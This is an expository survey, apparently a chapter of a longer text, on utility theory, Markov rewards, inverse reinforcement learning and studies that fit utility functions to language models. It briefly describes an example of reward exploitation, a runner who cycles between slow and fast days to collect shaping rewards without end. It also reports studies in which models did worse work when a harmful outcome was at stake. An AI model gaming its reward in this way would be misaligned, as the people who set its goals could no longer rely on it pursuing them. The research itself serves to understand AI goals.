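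Bolker's theorem still requires complete preferences, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on decision theory, so it doesn't help Maria choose between law and music. The same preferences can also fit two probability functions that rank the likelihood of two propositions differently. The philosopher Isaac Levi objected that it makes no sense for people to assign probabilities to their own actions, as Jeffrey's theory requires. James Joyce and Wlodek Rabinowicz, whose replies are listed in the encyclopedia's *Notes to Decision Theory*, argue that such probabilities make sense and that people often need them to deliberate.

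In *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, London and Mohseni (2025) use the framework to study people who divide their options more finely as they think. In their example, an arborist and a baker both want the same rare orange. At first they see only two options, dividing it or fighting over it. On reflection, they notice that the arborist wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind, so one way of dividing the orange suits them both.

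London and Mohseni assume that the value the arborist now gives an option equals the average value she expects to give it after more thought. Suppose "divide the orange" is worth 5 to her, and she discovers that it covers two equally likely arrangements, one worth 9 and the other 1. The average is still 5, but if she can choose the arrangement, she can now get 9. London and Mohseni prove that, under broad conditions, a person should expect to gain by refining her options before choosing. They distinguish this refinement from the changes in basic values that parenthood can bring, because the arborist is only working out what she already cares about.

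Refining works when the old proposition can still be true, as "my friend is well" can after Maria learns about atoms. It doesn't help the person who valued the happiness of ghosts. Once that person is certain that ghosts don't exist, "the ghosts are happy" has a probability of zero and drops out of the ranking, and the framework doesn't determine what, if anything, should replace it.

### A button with no deadline

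Demski also objects to the requirement that a computer be able to calculate the utility of a world. Suppose you have to press a button, and it doesn't matter when. The utility is 10 if you ever press it and −10 if you never do.

We can write each possible world as an endless string of digits, with a 0 for each day without a press and a 1 for the day you press the button. A program could read the digits and output 10 when it found a 1. But if you never press the button, the program will read forever. After a million zeros the utility could still turn out to be 10 or −10, so no program can calculate it for every string, even approximately. Yet the preference seems easy to understand. For example, Maria might hope that her grandmother's lost letters will turn up one day, and not mind when.

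In the Jeffrey–Bolker framework, you don't need to calculate the utility of a whole string. You need only the probability p that you will ever press the button, which gives an expected utility of 10p − 10(1 − p). Suppose you start with a 50% chance of never pressing it, a 25% chance of pressing it on the first day, 12.5% on the second, and so on, halving each day. If the days pass without a press, the figures change like this:

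| Days without a press | Chance of ever pressing | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 |
| 1 | 33% | −3.3 |
| 2 | 20% | −6 |
| 5 | 3% | −9.4 |

Each figure takes a moment to calculate, and pressing the button immediately guarantees 10. Demski admits that harder versions remain unsolved. If waiting brings some benefit, an agent could put off pressing the button forever while always believing it would press it later.

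Vanessa Kosoy, another AI researcher, doubts that we need preferences like this. She argues that researchers should first understand agents whose utility functions a computer can calculate. The button function becomes computable if the utility of pressing falls with each day of delay and approaches the utility of never pressing. Suppose pressing on day n has a utility of 20 × 0.9ⁿ − 10, and never pressing still has a utility of −10. After 28 days without a press, the final utility must be between −10 and about −9.06, so a program can stop reading there and estimate it with an error of less than 1.

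She also points out that without computability there may be no best plan. If pressing on day n had a utility of 11 − 1/n, each day would be slightly better than the one before, but never pressing would still be worst. Demski replies that an agent could aim to limit how far it falls short instead of looking for the best plan. He wants to allow for such preferences in case some people have them.

Kosoy's strongest objection is that valuing propositions doesn't always make it possible to calculate expected utility. Suppose someone picks a computer program at random, and the button gets pressed on day n if the program finishes after exactly n steps. We can calculate the probability of whatever happens over any finite number of days. But the probability that the button is ever pressed is the probability that a random program eventually finishes, which no computer can calculate to arbitrary accuracy.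 The expected utility can't be calculated either. The figures in the table are easy to calculate because they start from simple probabilities, but the Jeffrey–Bolker framework doesn't guarantee that an agent's probabilities will be simple.

### Everyday concepts or no fixed concepts?

Kosoy agrees with Demski that a utility function shouldn't take microscopic physics as its input, but she thinks this is a reason to choose a different input, not to give up utility functions. If Maria cares about people, her function can take people as its input. Physics then helps her predict what will happen to them, just as learning about bacteria helps a parent keep a child healthy without changing what the parent wants.

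Demski doubts that people's values belong to any fixed set of everyday concepts. Someone may think about a forest as an economist in the morning and as a nature lover in the afternoon, and may never finish working out how the two views fit together. Kosoy answers that Maria's concept of a person can have fuzzy boundaries and many adjustable details. She accepts that it would be hard to write down, but thinks something like it clearly exists. She would treat shifts between views as changes in a person's preferences over time, which a machine would have to learn about, rather than as something a theory of rationality should explain.

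In her review of *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, Kosoy says the Jeffrey–Bolker framework offers at best a hint of a solution to ontological crises. A full solution would have to specify the language of the propositions and how observations change their values, then prove that agents built this way choose well. Her own proposal, which she acknowledges also has drawbacks, keeps utility functions but replaces ordinary probabilities with infra-Bayesianism. *Modeling Concepts Probabilistically* explains that infra-Bayesianism uses imprecise probabilities to give guarantees even when the truth isn't among the possibilities the agent considered.

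Demski later conceded that he had set up "a false dichotomy for illustration" by combining separate points about beliefs, utility and computability. The two approaches are closer than his title suggests, because anyone with probabilities and a utility function over worlds can use them to calculate values for propositions, and those values will obey Jeffrey's averaging rule. The remaining dispute is whether it is ever worth starting from the propositions instead. The older approach is still standard. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, defines utility over the sequences of events in an agent's own model, while noting that the world may not behave as the model predicts.

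Kosoy's approach handles the case of Maria's friends well, because "person" remains a useful concept after she learns physics. It is less helpful if the everyday concept turns out to be mistaken. Suppose Maria brings flowers to her grandmother's grave because she believes her grandmother's ghost enjoys them, and then she stops believing in ghosts. She might stop bringing flowers, or she might decide that she had been honouring her grandmother's memory all along and keep bringing them. Her old utility function, which assigned a number to the ghost's happiness, is consistent with either decision.

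## Can a running score computed from data express every goal?

Most of the utility functions discussed so far score a whole outcome or a whole history. In reinforcement learning, machines learn by trial and error and usually collect rewards step by step instead, as AIXI does. Sutton's reward hypothesis implies that such rewards can express every goal. Taha, in *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*, dates the hypothesis to 2004, and *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (2025) describes it as central to current reinforcement-learning theory.

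Designers usually make the reward depend only on where the agent is now and what it does there. Researchers call this a Markov reward. It is easy to store and to learn from, but it can't express some simple goals.

### Two rooms

Suppose an agent always passes through the same two rooms in the same order and chooses the left or right side of each. The goal is to take the same side in both rooms, whether left or right. Let r₁(L) be the reward for going left in the first room, r₂(R) the reward for going right in the second, and so on. Left–left and right–right must each score higher than both left–right and right–left.

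Left–left must beat left–right:

r₁(L) + r₂(L) > r₁(L) + r₂(R), so r₂(L) > r₂(R).

Right–right must beat right–left:

r₁(R) + r₂(R) > r₁(R) + r₂(L), so r₂(R) > r₂(L).

These contradict each other, so no such rewards exist. Many designers discount later rewards, for example by counting the second one at 90%, but that doesn't help. Any positive discount factor cancels out, and a factor of zero makes left–left and left–right tie.

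The designer could give a reward of 1 for each left turn. The agent would go left twice and meet the goal. But going right twice, which also meets the goal, would score 0, less than either visit that fails it. If something blocked the left side of the first room, the agent would go right and then left, which scores 1 but fails the goal.

### Three kinds of task

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, imagine a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind and chooses rewards to convey it to a learning agent, Bob. Alice can define the task in three ways, two of which concern policies, the rules that pick an action in each situation:

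| Kind of task | What Alice specifies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Set of acceptable policies | Which policies are good enough | Left–left or right–right |
| Ordering of policies | Which policies are better than which others | Left–left is best, right–right is second, and the rest are worst |
| Ordering of trajectories | Which sequences of situations and actions are better than which others | Reaching the goal within 30 steps beats never reaching it |

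For each kind, Abel and colleagues prove that there are environments and tasks for which no Markov reward works. In their main example, the reverse of the one above, an agent must act differently in two places. In another, a robot on a grid must always move in the same direction, but any direction will do. Some environments have no such tasks. In a single room, for example, Alice can express any set of acceptable actions by giving 1 to those actions and 0 to the rest.

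Sometimes the answer depends on whether Alice requires all acceptable visits to have the same total reward. Suppose every visit to the two rooms is acceptable except right–right. A reward of 1 for each left turn gives the three acceptable visits higher totals than right–right. But if those three totals must also be equal, then r₁(L) must equal r₁(R) and r₂(L) must equal r₂(R), so right–right has the same total too.

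Abel and colleagues also tested random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four situations and three actions. In nearly every setting, Markov rewards couldn't express some of the sets, and they could express fewer when the acceptable policies differed more from one another. But people rarely want a random set of policies, so these results don't show how often designers run into the problem in practice.

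Alice can use an efficient algorithm to check whether any reward function expresses her task. It treats the rewards as unknowns in a list of inequalities like those for the two rooms, and either solves them or reports that no solution exists. Alice has to know which environment Bob will be in, because some tasks have a suitable reward function in each of two environments but no single one that works in both.

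### The fifth axiom

Bowling and colleagues ask what a goal must be like for Markov rewards to express it. They describe a goal as preferences over histories and over lotteries whose outcomes are histories. One policy is better than another if, after some number of steps, it always produces a better lottery. If these preferences satisfy the four axioms, a utility function u can score whole histories. Breaking that score into Markov rewards requires a fifth axiom, which they call temporal γ-indifference.

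Take two possible futures, A and B, and add the same step t to the start of both. The fifth axiom requires the difference in value between them to change by a factor γ(t), which lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on the added step:

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) [u(A) − u(B)].

Here t·A means the step t followed by A. Adding the step can preserve, shrink or remove the difference, but can't reverse it. The original axiom uses only preferences between lotteries. When γ(t) is 1, for example, an agent that satisfies the axiom and has equal chances of getting A or B doesn't mind which of them the extra step comes before.

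The running score follows quickly. Let B be the empty history, in which nothing happens, and set its utility to 0. If we write r(t) for the utility of the step t alone and h for any history, the equation becomes

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t) u(h).

A history's utility is therefore the reward for its first step plus the discounted utility of the rest. With rewards of 5, 3 and 2 and a discount factor of 0.9, the utility is 5 + 0.9 × (3 + 0.9 × 2) = 9.32. If a step has a factor of 0, nothing after it counts, as at the end of a game. Bowling and colleagues prove that such an r and γ exist if and only if the preferences satisfy all five axioms.

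The two-room goal violates the fifth. After a left turn in the first room, going left in the second is better than going right, and after a right turn it is worse. Promises have the same structure. If Maria promised last week to help a friend move on Saturday, helping is better than staying home, but without the promise she might reasonably prefer to stay home.

Preferences about waiting can violate it too. Many people prefer $100 today to $110 tomorrow, but prefer $110 in 101 days to $100 in 100 days. Adding the same 100 uneventful days before both options reverses their ranking.

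### Rewards that remember

A reward that depends on the whole history doesn't need the fifth axiom. Bowling and colleagues point out that we can reward each step t by how much it changes the utility of the history h before it:

r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h).

These rewards add up to the utility of the complete history, because all the other terms cancel. In the two rooms, the first turn earns 0 and the second earns 1 if it matches the first. Every goal that satisfies the four axioms has a running score of this kind.

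A reward that depends on the agent's whole history can take far more memory than a Markov reward, which depends only on the current experience. If an agent can have 10 different experiences at each step, a Markov reward needs only 10 numbers. After 20 steps there are 10²⁰ possible histories, and each may need its own number. Real agents and human observers may be unable to compute such a reward. The designer also needs the utility function before she can divide it into rewards, so the method doesn't help her find it.

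A little memory is often enough for a Markov reward to express a goal. The two-room agent has to remember only its first turn, so that "second room after going left" and "second room after going right" count as different situations. Similarly, if Maria's calendar shows her promise on Saturday morning, her latest data include what she needs to know about last week.

*History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) starts from preferences that may depend on the whole history. It gives conditions under which a step-by-step calculation can represent them, and uses this result to replace the history with a smaller summary. One condition is that a person always agrees with her future self. Parfit's young Russian, who expected to lose his ideals, would not meet this condition.

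### Whose data?

Bowling and colleagues distinguish two sources of reward. With subjective goals, the agent can compute the reward from its own observations. With objective goals, a designer has preferences over what she observes and sends the agent rewards based on those preferences. The theorem covers both cases, but in the second the axioms apply to the designer's histories instead of the agent's.

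A designer who sees both rooms can therefore reward matching turns even if the agent keeps no record of its first turn. But the agent will struggle to learn from this reward, because turning left in the second room will sometimes earn 1 and sometimes 0 for no reason it can detect.

An "objective" reward in this sense can still depend on data rather than on the facts. Suppose Maria buys a robot to look after her daughter and rewards it according to what she sees on her phone. The reward now depends on Maria's data instead of the robot's own camera, but a photograph taped over Maria's lens would still mislead her. In the special case where the designer observes the true state of the environment, the reward can depend on the world itself. This is realistic in a computer game or a simulation, but not in Maria's living room.

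### One number or several?

In *Reward is enough* (2021), Sutton, David Silver and two colleagues defended the bolder idea that all the abilities we call intelligence can be understood as serving to maximise reward. In *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), Vamplew, Smith and colleagues replied that a single number per step is too little and recommended vector-valued rewards, which give a separate number for each objective.

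Silver and colleagues said that one reward can represent a weighted combination of several objectives. Vamplew and colleagues answer that weighted sums exclude some reasonable compromises. Suppose a kitchen robot can cook three menus, which score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) for taste and health. If taste has a weight of w and health 1 − w, the menus' weighted totals are 10w, 10(1 − w) and 4. One of the first two totals is always at least 5, so no choice of weights selects the balanced menu, though many people would prefer it.

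A single utility function can select the balanced menu, for instance by scoring each menu by the lower of its two totals. But it is harder to give the robot that score one meal at a time. After a tasty lunch it should cook a healthy dinner, and after a healthy lunch a tasty one, which is the two-room problem with opposite sides. Keeping two running totals solves this, because the robot can use them as memory when it chooses dinner. The example is therefore an objection to a single Markov reward, but not to a single utility function.

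Separate rewards also make it easier to adapt. If a doctor tells the robot's owner to eat less sugar, a robot that has learned about taste and health separately can change its cooking at once, while one that has learned only from a combined score has to learn again.

Vamplew and colleagues find the same pattern in animals, which have separate drives for food, water, social contact and much else. Even salt has several signals, including taste and the concentration of the blood. They argue that one signal couldn't combine pain, which needs an immediate response, with hunger, which can wait for days, but a single score could penalise pain heavily at once and let the penalty for hunger grow. The body uses separate signals to track its needs, but an animal that is both hungry and in pain still has to deal with one of them first.

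### Limits, risk and possibility

Some goals fail before the fifth axiom becomes relevant, because no utility function represents them at all. Bowling and colleagues show this for goals that combine a total to maximise with a limit on another average. Take a self-driving taxi that should earn as much as possible while using at most 10 units of energy a day on average:

| Plan | Earnings | Energy |
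|---|---|---|
| Drive fast | 10 | 20 |
| Drive slowly | 4 | 10 |
| Stay parked | 0 | 0 |

Driving slowly ranks above driving fast because driving fast exceeds the limit. The ranking reverses when each plan is combined with a 50% chance of staying parked. The mixture with fast driving earns 5 and uses 10 on average, which is within the limit, while the mixture with slow driving earns only 2. This reversal violates independence. The goal also violates continuity. Slow driving is better than staying parked, but adding any chance of fast driving breaks the limit and makes the lottery worse than staying parked, so no probability makes the two equally good. The taxi's best policy is to toss a coin each morning to decide between driving fast and staying parked.

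In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024), Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate examine three kinds of goals that are difficult to express as a running score: those with several objectives, those sensitive to risk, and "modal" goals, which concern what an agent could do as well as what it does.

Bowling and colleagues give an example of the second class. An agent receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses to add 0 or 1. Its goal is to maximize its average total minus a penalty for variance. If it always adds 1, its total is 1 or 2, with an average of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25. If it adds the opposite of what it received, its total is always 1. With a penalty of 3 per unit of variance, the first policy scores 0.75 and the second scores 1. The agent should therefore choose the second policy, which requires it to remember what it received.

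Bowling and colleagues attribute the failure to the fifth axiom and suggest adding the missing memory to the situation. That can produce the right behaviour here, but no amount of memory lets a utility function reproduce this same scoring rule, because the rule violates independence. It ranks a certain 2 above a certain 1, but it gives an equal chance of 2 or 1 a score of only 0.75, which is worse than a certain 1.

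An example of a modal goal is that a delivery robot must always be able to get back to its charger. Suppose two buildings are identical, except that in one a door locks behind the robot. If the robot makes the same trip through both buildings and never tries to go back through the door, a reward based on rooms and actions gives both trips the same total, although the robot met its goal in only one building. A designer who knows the building can penalise entering the room with the locking door, but the same penalty would be a mistake in the other building.

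### When two numbers are needed

Shakerinava and colleagues identify a simple condition, Safety First, under which a single number can't represent someone's preferences. Under this condition, a lottery with any chance of a particular disaster is worse than every lottery with no chance of it, as any risk of death was for Maria. Hausner's lists of numbers can represent such preferences, but his theorem doesn't specify the length of the list. Shakerinava and colleagues prove that two numbers are enough if continuity holds among the safe outcomes and the other three axioms hold throughout. Disaster gets (−1, 0), and a safe outcome gets (0, its ordinary utility).

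To extend this to sequences, they assume that past events don't change how an agent ranks later ones. If an ordinary step e comes before an uncertain future τ, the two numbers are

u(e·τ) = (u₁(τ), (1 + u₁(τ)) r(e) + γ(e) u₂(τ)).

The first number is minus the probability of disaster, so 1 + u₁(τ) is the chance of avoiding it. The step's reward is multiplied by that chance because all disasters are equally bad, whatever the agent earned beforehand. Suppose a step earns 5, then leads to disaster with a 10% chance and otherwise to a future worth 2. Without discounting, the result is (−0.1, 0.9 × 5 + 0.9 × 2) = (−0.1, 6.3). A safe alternative worth (0, 1) is better because its first number is higher.

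These preferences violate only continuity, whereas the taxi's also violate independence. As a result, under standard assumptions about discounting, an agent with a finite number of situations and actions has a policy that is best from every starting point and never chooses actions at random.

The paper acknowledges that one number may still be enough in a known environment. For example, if any two policies with different risks of disaster differ in that risk by at least 0.1 percentage points, and their other rewards never differ by more than 100, a penalty above 100,000 for disaster always ranks the safer policy higher. Using two numbers in order of priority doesn't help in the two rooms, however, because the agent's first turn still can't change how it ranks its options for the second.

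### Reward as one language among several

A goal written as a Markov reward must satisfy all five axioms. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) give the example of a walk on the beach and a breakfast, which would have to be measured on the same scale. They recommend being open to other languages for goals, and Abel and Ho (2026) develop this suggestion in *The syntax and semantics of goals*.

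Abel and Ho compare a reward function to a sentence, and treat the ranking of policies it produces as its meaning. Two reward functions mean the same thing if they rank all policies the same way. The wording can still matter, though. "Cook at home more" describes roughly the same behaviour as "eat out less" but is easier to plan around, because a person can start by choosing a dish.

Small changes in how a reward is worded can also change the behaviour it encourages. Suppose a marathon runner gives herself an extra reward of 1 for every minute she improves on the previous day's time. She can then collect rewards forever by alternating slow and fast days. If she also loses 1 for every minute she slows down, the cycle earns her nothing overall. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed in 1999 that extra rewards need this kind of balance to be sure of leaving the best behaviour unchanged.

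Abel and Ho list about a dozen goal languages, including these four that can express goals a Markov reward can't:

| Language | What the designer writes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Constrained reward | A total to maximise and limits on other totals | Earn as much as possible on 10 units of energy a day |
| Lexicographic reward | Several totals in order of priority | Minimise the risk of disaster, then maximise earnings |
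| Temporal logic | A statement about the order of events | Go left and then left, or right and then right |
| Reward program | A program that produces rewards | Give a bonus for every third delivery |

Markov rewards remain popular because they make planning easier. If the past can't change how an agent ranks its possible futures, the agent can work backwards and calculate the best action for each situation once, instead of once for every history that leads to it. Abel and Ho suggest that researchers chose the standard rules for adding up rewards to keep this calculation simple.

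They still expect that any account of goals related to experience can be expressed as some kind of preference relation. Such a relation could leave law and music unranked, or make Saturday's choice depend on last week's promise. A Markov reward ranks every pair, and it can depend on the promise only if Saturday's data include it.

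## If a utility function fits someone's choices, does it show what they care about?

A designer has to know what a goal is before she can write it down, whatever language she uses. Maria may be unable to state her utility function, but a machine could try to infer it by watching what she does. Researchers call this inverse reinforcement learning, because the machine starts from the behaviour and looks for rewards that would explain it.

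### From choices to numbers

People don't always pick what they like best, so the machine needs a rule that connects utilities with choices and allows for mistakes. AI researchers most often use one called Boltzmann rationality, after a formula in physics. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues write it as

P(c) ∝ exp(β E[U(c)]).

The probability of choosing an option c increases with its expected utility, and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. With only two options, A and B, the formula becomes

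P(A) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−β [U(A) − U(B)])).

On the scale from 0 to 1, Maria's concert had a utility of 1 and dinner 0.7, a gap of 0.3. If she faces this choice every Friday, the formula gives:

| β | Chance that she picks the concert |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 57% |
| 5 | 82% |
| 20 | 99.8% |

An observer has to infer both β and the utility gap from the choices. Suppose Maria goes to the concert on 82 Fridays out of 100. The natural logarithm of 82/18 is about 1.5, so β times the gap must be about 1.5. A gap of 0.3 with β = 5 fits, and so does a gap of 1.5 with β = 1. This ambiguity matters little if β is the same for all her choices, because the unit of utility is arbitrary. But a gap of −0.3 with β = −5 fits just as well, and in that case Maria prefers dinner but usually goes to the concert. Researchers exclude this possibility by assuming that β isn't negative, but her choices on the 100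 Fridays don't support that assumption.

The formula also treats mistakes as random, although many are systematic. Suppose Maria means to go to bed at eleven, but on nine nights out of ten she watches television until one. With β = 1, the observer concludes that late television has about 2.2 more utility for her than sleep. Another year of the same behavior would only make the observer more confident in that conclusion.

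### Rewards that fit everything

The problem remains even if the person never makes a mistake. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell showed in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) that many different reward functions can make the same behaviour optimal. The extreme case is a reward of zero everywhere. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains that every policy is optimal under this reward, so it is always a possible solution. If every option for Friday evening is worth 0 to Maria, going to the concert is as good as anything else.

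Ng and Russell suggested choosing rewards that make the observed behaviour better than the alternatives by as much as possible. This excludes zero rewards, which make everything equally good. But a perfect chooser who slightly prefers concerts to dinners acts exactly like one who can't stand dinners, so their method may exaggerate how strongly she prefers concerts.

Observing more of someone's choices can remove some of the ambiguity. Maria walks to work through the park, perhaps because she likes the park or because it is the shortest route. If the city opens a shorter path and she still goes through the park, she isn't just taking the shortest route.

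### What someone wants and how they pursue it

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) argues that more observation can't remove the ambiguity about what a person wants if the observer doesn't know how well the person pursues it.

Armstrong and Mindermann model a person as a reward function R and a planner p, which turns the rewards into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. If π is the person's policy, then p(R) = π. They assume that the observer already knows π perfectly and only has to divide it into a planner and a reward function.

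Every reward function turns out to be possible, because some planner ignores rewards altogether and always produces π. These five readings all fit Maria's behaviour exactly:

| What Maria wants | How she pursues it |
|---|---|
| Nothing, since every reward is 0 | She acts as she does whatever the rewards are |
| To do exactly what she does, with a reward of 1 for each action she takes and 0 for any other | She picks the action with the highest immediate reward |
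| To avoid what she does, with a reward of −1 for each action she takes and 0 for any other | She picks the action with the lowest immediate reward |
| R, a sensible list of human concerns | She pursues it with ordinary human biases, p |
| −R, the opposite of all those concerns | She pursues it with the reversed planner, −p |

The second row is the trivial utility function that fits any behaviour, even a robot's twitches. In the last row, the reversed planner −p takes any reward function and produces the behaviour that p would produce from its negative, so (−p)(−R) = p(R) = π. If Maria perfectly maximises R, the last row describes her as wanting −R but perfectly minimising it.

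For example, suppose Maria cooks for her daughter every evening. The sensible reading is that she wants the girl to eat well, but her cooking also fits the reversed reading, that she wants the girl to go hungry and always chooses actions that defeat this goal. Asking Maria doesn't help, because her answers are also behaviour. On the reversed reading, she would still say that she wants her daughter to eat.

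### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

Simplicity, which scientists usually use to dismiss absurd explanations, gives us little reason to reject the reversed reading, even though it sounds absurd. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that writes it out. Adding a few characters to flip the two signs turns a program for the sensible reading into one for the reversed reading, and vice versa, so the shortest programs for the two readings are nearly the same length.

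The first three readings do even better, because they are always close to the shortest possible explanation. Suppose the simplest pair of planner and rewards that fits Maria's behaviour takes a program of 1,000,000 bits. A short extra step applies the planner to the rewards to produce her policy, and another turns the policy into any of the first three readings. If these steps together take 500 bits, none of those readings needs more than 1,000,500 bits.

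Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the sensible reading is much longer, because it has to specify when Maria goes wrong and by how much. They mention an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of human biases would have to include such details. It would also have to define what counts as a mistake, which people disagree about. In 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people which answers to Allais's problems were rational. Participants disagreed, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

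The claim that the sensible reading is longer is a conjecture. It could be false if Maria's brain contains something like a planner and a set of rewards, because the shortest description of her behaviour may then include both. The sensible reading would then be about as short as the first three, but choosing the shortest reading still wouldn't single it out. Program length also depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language in which the sensible reading is very short, but they would already have to know which reading was sensible.

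### What assumptions add

To choose between the readings, an observer needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions. These are beliefs about what people are likely to want, or about what counts as roughly rational, that can't come from observing behaviour alone. For example, assuming that β is positive implies that Maria prefers the concert, and assuming that β is 5 fixes the gap at 0.3. We might also assume that what she says the next morning about her bedtime is better evidence of what she wants than what she does at midnight, which would make watching television late a mistake instead of a preference.

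People constantly make such judgements about each other and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions beyond a preference for simple explanations. These shared assumptions make the result less alarming in ordinary cases, since nobody seriously thinks Maria wants her daughter to starve. The result matters more where people disagree about what is rational. Someone who considers the Allais choices a mistake will infer different utilities from them than someone who accepts Buchak's theory, under which a cautious person can rationally make those choices.

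Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study how much an observer can learn about people's reward functions from their behaviour, given an assumption about how they choose. They consider three common assumptions: that people choose perfectly, that they follow the Boltzmann formula, and that they follow a related rule that also favours varied behaviour. For each, they work out exactly which reward functions would produce the same behaviour, and how far a person can depart from the assumption before the inferred rewards become wrong. They expect that, except perhaps in very narrow domains, nobody will ever completely remove the ambiguity or find an assumption that fits people exactly.

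The earlier studies they review suggest that the damage varies. Cao and colleagues showed in 2021 that when people choose by a known noisy rule, combining observations from several environments reduces the ambiguity. Chan and colleagues, also in 2021, found that wrong assumptions about human biases can cause large errors in the inferred rewards, but that the errors shrink as the assumptions improve. Freedman and colleagues found in 2020 that a mistake about which options a person had can be catastrophic. Suppose Maria goes to dinner because the concert has sold out. An observer who doesn't know it sold out will conclude that she prefers dinner to the concert.

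How much this matters depends on what the rewards are for. Skalse and Abate point out that a machine built only to imitate someone doesn't need to find their true preferences. If a car has to copy Maria's driving on familiar roads, any reward function that produces the same driving will do. But if a machine has to help her in situations she has never faced, fitting her past behaviour isn't enough, because reward functions that fit it equally well may imply different preferences in those new situations.

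### Utility functions fitted to language models

Experimenters can ask a person only a limited number of questions, and can rarely check whether the answers match what the person works to get. Asking and checking are both easier with language models, the programs behind chatbots. A researcher can ask a model thousands of questions, each in a fresh conversation, and then give it a task to see whether its earlier answers predict how well it does.

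Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". The models had to reply with only "A" or "B". The full list of 500 outcomes gives 124,750 possible pairs, so by default they used a method that picks about 9,000 informative ones. They asked about each selected pair 20 times, ten times in each order.

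They then fitted a utility function that allows for noise. Each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a spread σ(x), and the probability that the model chooses x over y is

P(x ≻ y) = Φ([μ(x) − μ(y)] ÷ √[σ(x)² + σ(y)²]),

where Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below a value. If x averages 1, y averages 0 and both have a spread of 1, the model should choose x about 76% of the time. A computer adjusts the averages and spreads until the predicted probabilities match the answers as closely as possible.

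Mazeika and colleagues checked the fit by using the numbers to predict answers they had left out of the fitting. They predicted 92.0% correctly for OpenAI's GPT-4o, compared with 50.3% for a program that answered at random. The fit was better for larger models, which also did better on a test of general knowledge. Circular preferences became rarer as models grew, falling below 1% of sampled triples in the largest. The more capable models also came closer to valuing lotteries at their expected utility.

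Mazeika and colleagues conclude that language models have value systems "in a meaningful sense". As evidence, they report that a simple formula could predict an outcome's fitted utility from the internal activity of larger models, so the ranking is unlikely to be an accident of the fitting method. But that activity might help to produce the answer "A" or "B" and affect little else.

### Offering models what they chose

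Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether these rankings affect anything else. They used the same method to fit utility functions to seven models, with outcomes involving religions, animal species, countries and government policies. The functions predicted answers left out of the fitting with a mean accuracy of 0.944.

Next, they asked each model to write essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures and translations from Chinese. They told each model that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its entry won a competition. For each comparison, the model did the same task twice, once for an outcome from the top third of its own ranking and once for an outcome from the bottom third. Three other language models judged which entry was better without knowing what was at stake.

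If a model tried harder for outcomes it ranked highly, those entries should have won clearly more than half of the comparisons. Zhou and Ackerman ran 8,400 of these and also tried three other changes to the instructions:

| Instructions for one entry | Instructions for the other | How often the first entry won | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly ranked outcome at stake | Low-ranked outcome at stake | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
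| A plea to do well because the competition matters | No plea | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "You are a world-class" writer or translator | "You are a skilled" one | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful outcome at stake | No outcome mentioned | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

The plea shows that the models could write better and that the judges would notice. It doesn't show that the models wanted to win, since companies train them to follow instructions, and a plea for good work is close to an instruction.

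Unattractive outcomes don't seem to explain this result. The win rate didn't rise with the gap in utility between the two outcomes, and even the prospect of saving 1,000 human lives produced no better work than offering no outcome. Letting the models reason before they wrote their essays made no difference either.

The results for harmful outcomes complicate this. When Zhou and Ackerman chose causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid, the entries got worse, so what is at stake can affect a model's work. The main comparison included few harmful outcomes, because in three of the four categories even the low-ranked outcomes involved saving lives, so it is better evidence about choices between good outcomes than about choices between good and bad ones. The interval also doesn't rule out a small effect, and Zhou and Ackerman didn't test the most advanced models because of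 the cost.

Models' preferences did predict some behaviour other than writing quality in a 2026 study by Slama and colleagues, which Zhou and Ackerman cite. The preferences predicted the models' advice about donations and which requests they refused, but the results for task performance were mixed or null. Advising on donations is much more like answering a question about preferences than translating a text is, so a ranking may predict behaviour only where the task resembles the original questions.

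### Models as investors

In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) asked twelve models to choose between investments with different expected returns and risks, a kind of choice that people already delegate to machines.

A language model scores every word or symbol that could come next, then turns the scores into probabilities. Buchanan and Foster point out that this conversion is the Boltzmann formula, a noisy-choice rule, with the scores as utilities. Every language model therefore fits a utility function exactly on any single question, even if its answers are nonsense. Only comparing its answers to different questions can show whether the utilities are stable.

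Across questions, the models were consistent in many ways. They always favoured an investment with a higher return and a lower risk, and their scores for transitivity ranged from 0.857 to 1.000. Their choices approximately fitted the utility function

V = m − a(m² + s²),

where m is the expected return in per cent, s is its standard deviation and a measures dislike of risk. All twelve models had a positive a, from about 0.003 to 0.011. Suppose one investment returns 5% with a standard deviation of 10%, and another returns 9% with a standard deviation of 30%. With a = 0.003, their values are about 4.6 and 6.1, so the riskier one is better. With a = 0.011, they are about 3.6 and −1.8, so the safer one is better. Two people who gave the same vague instruction to different models could therefore end up with very different investments.

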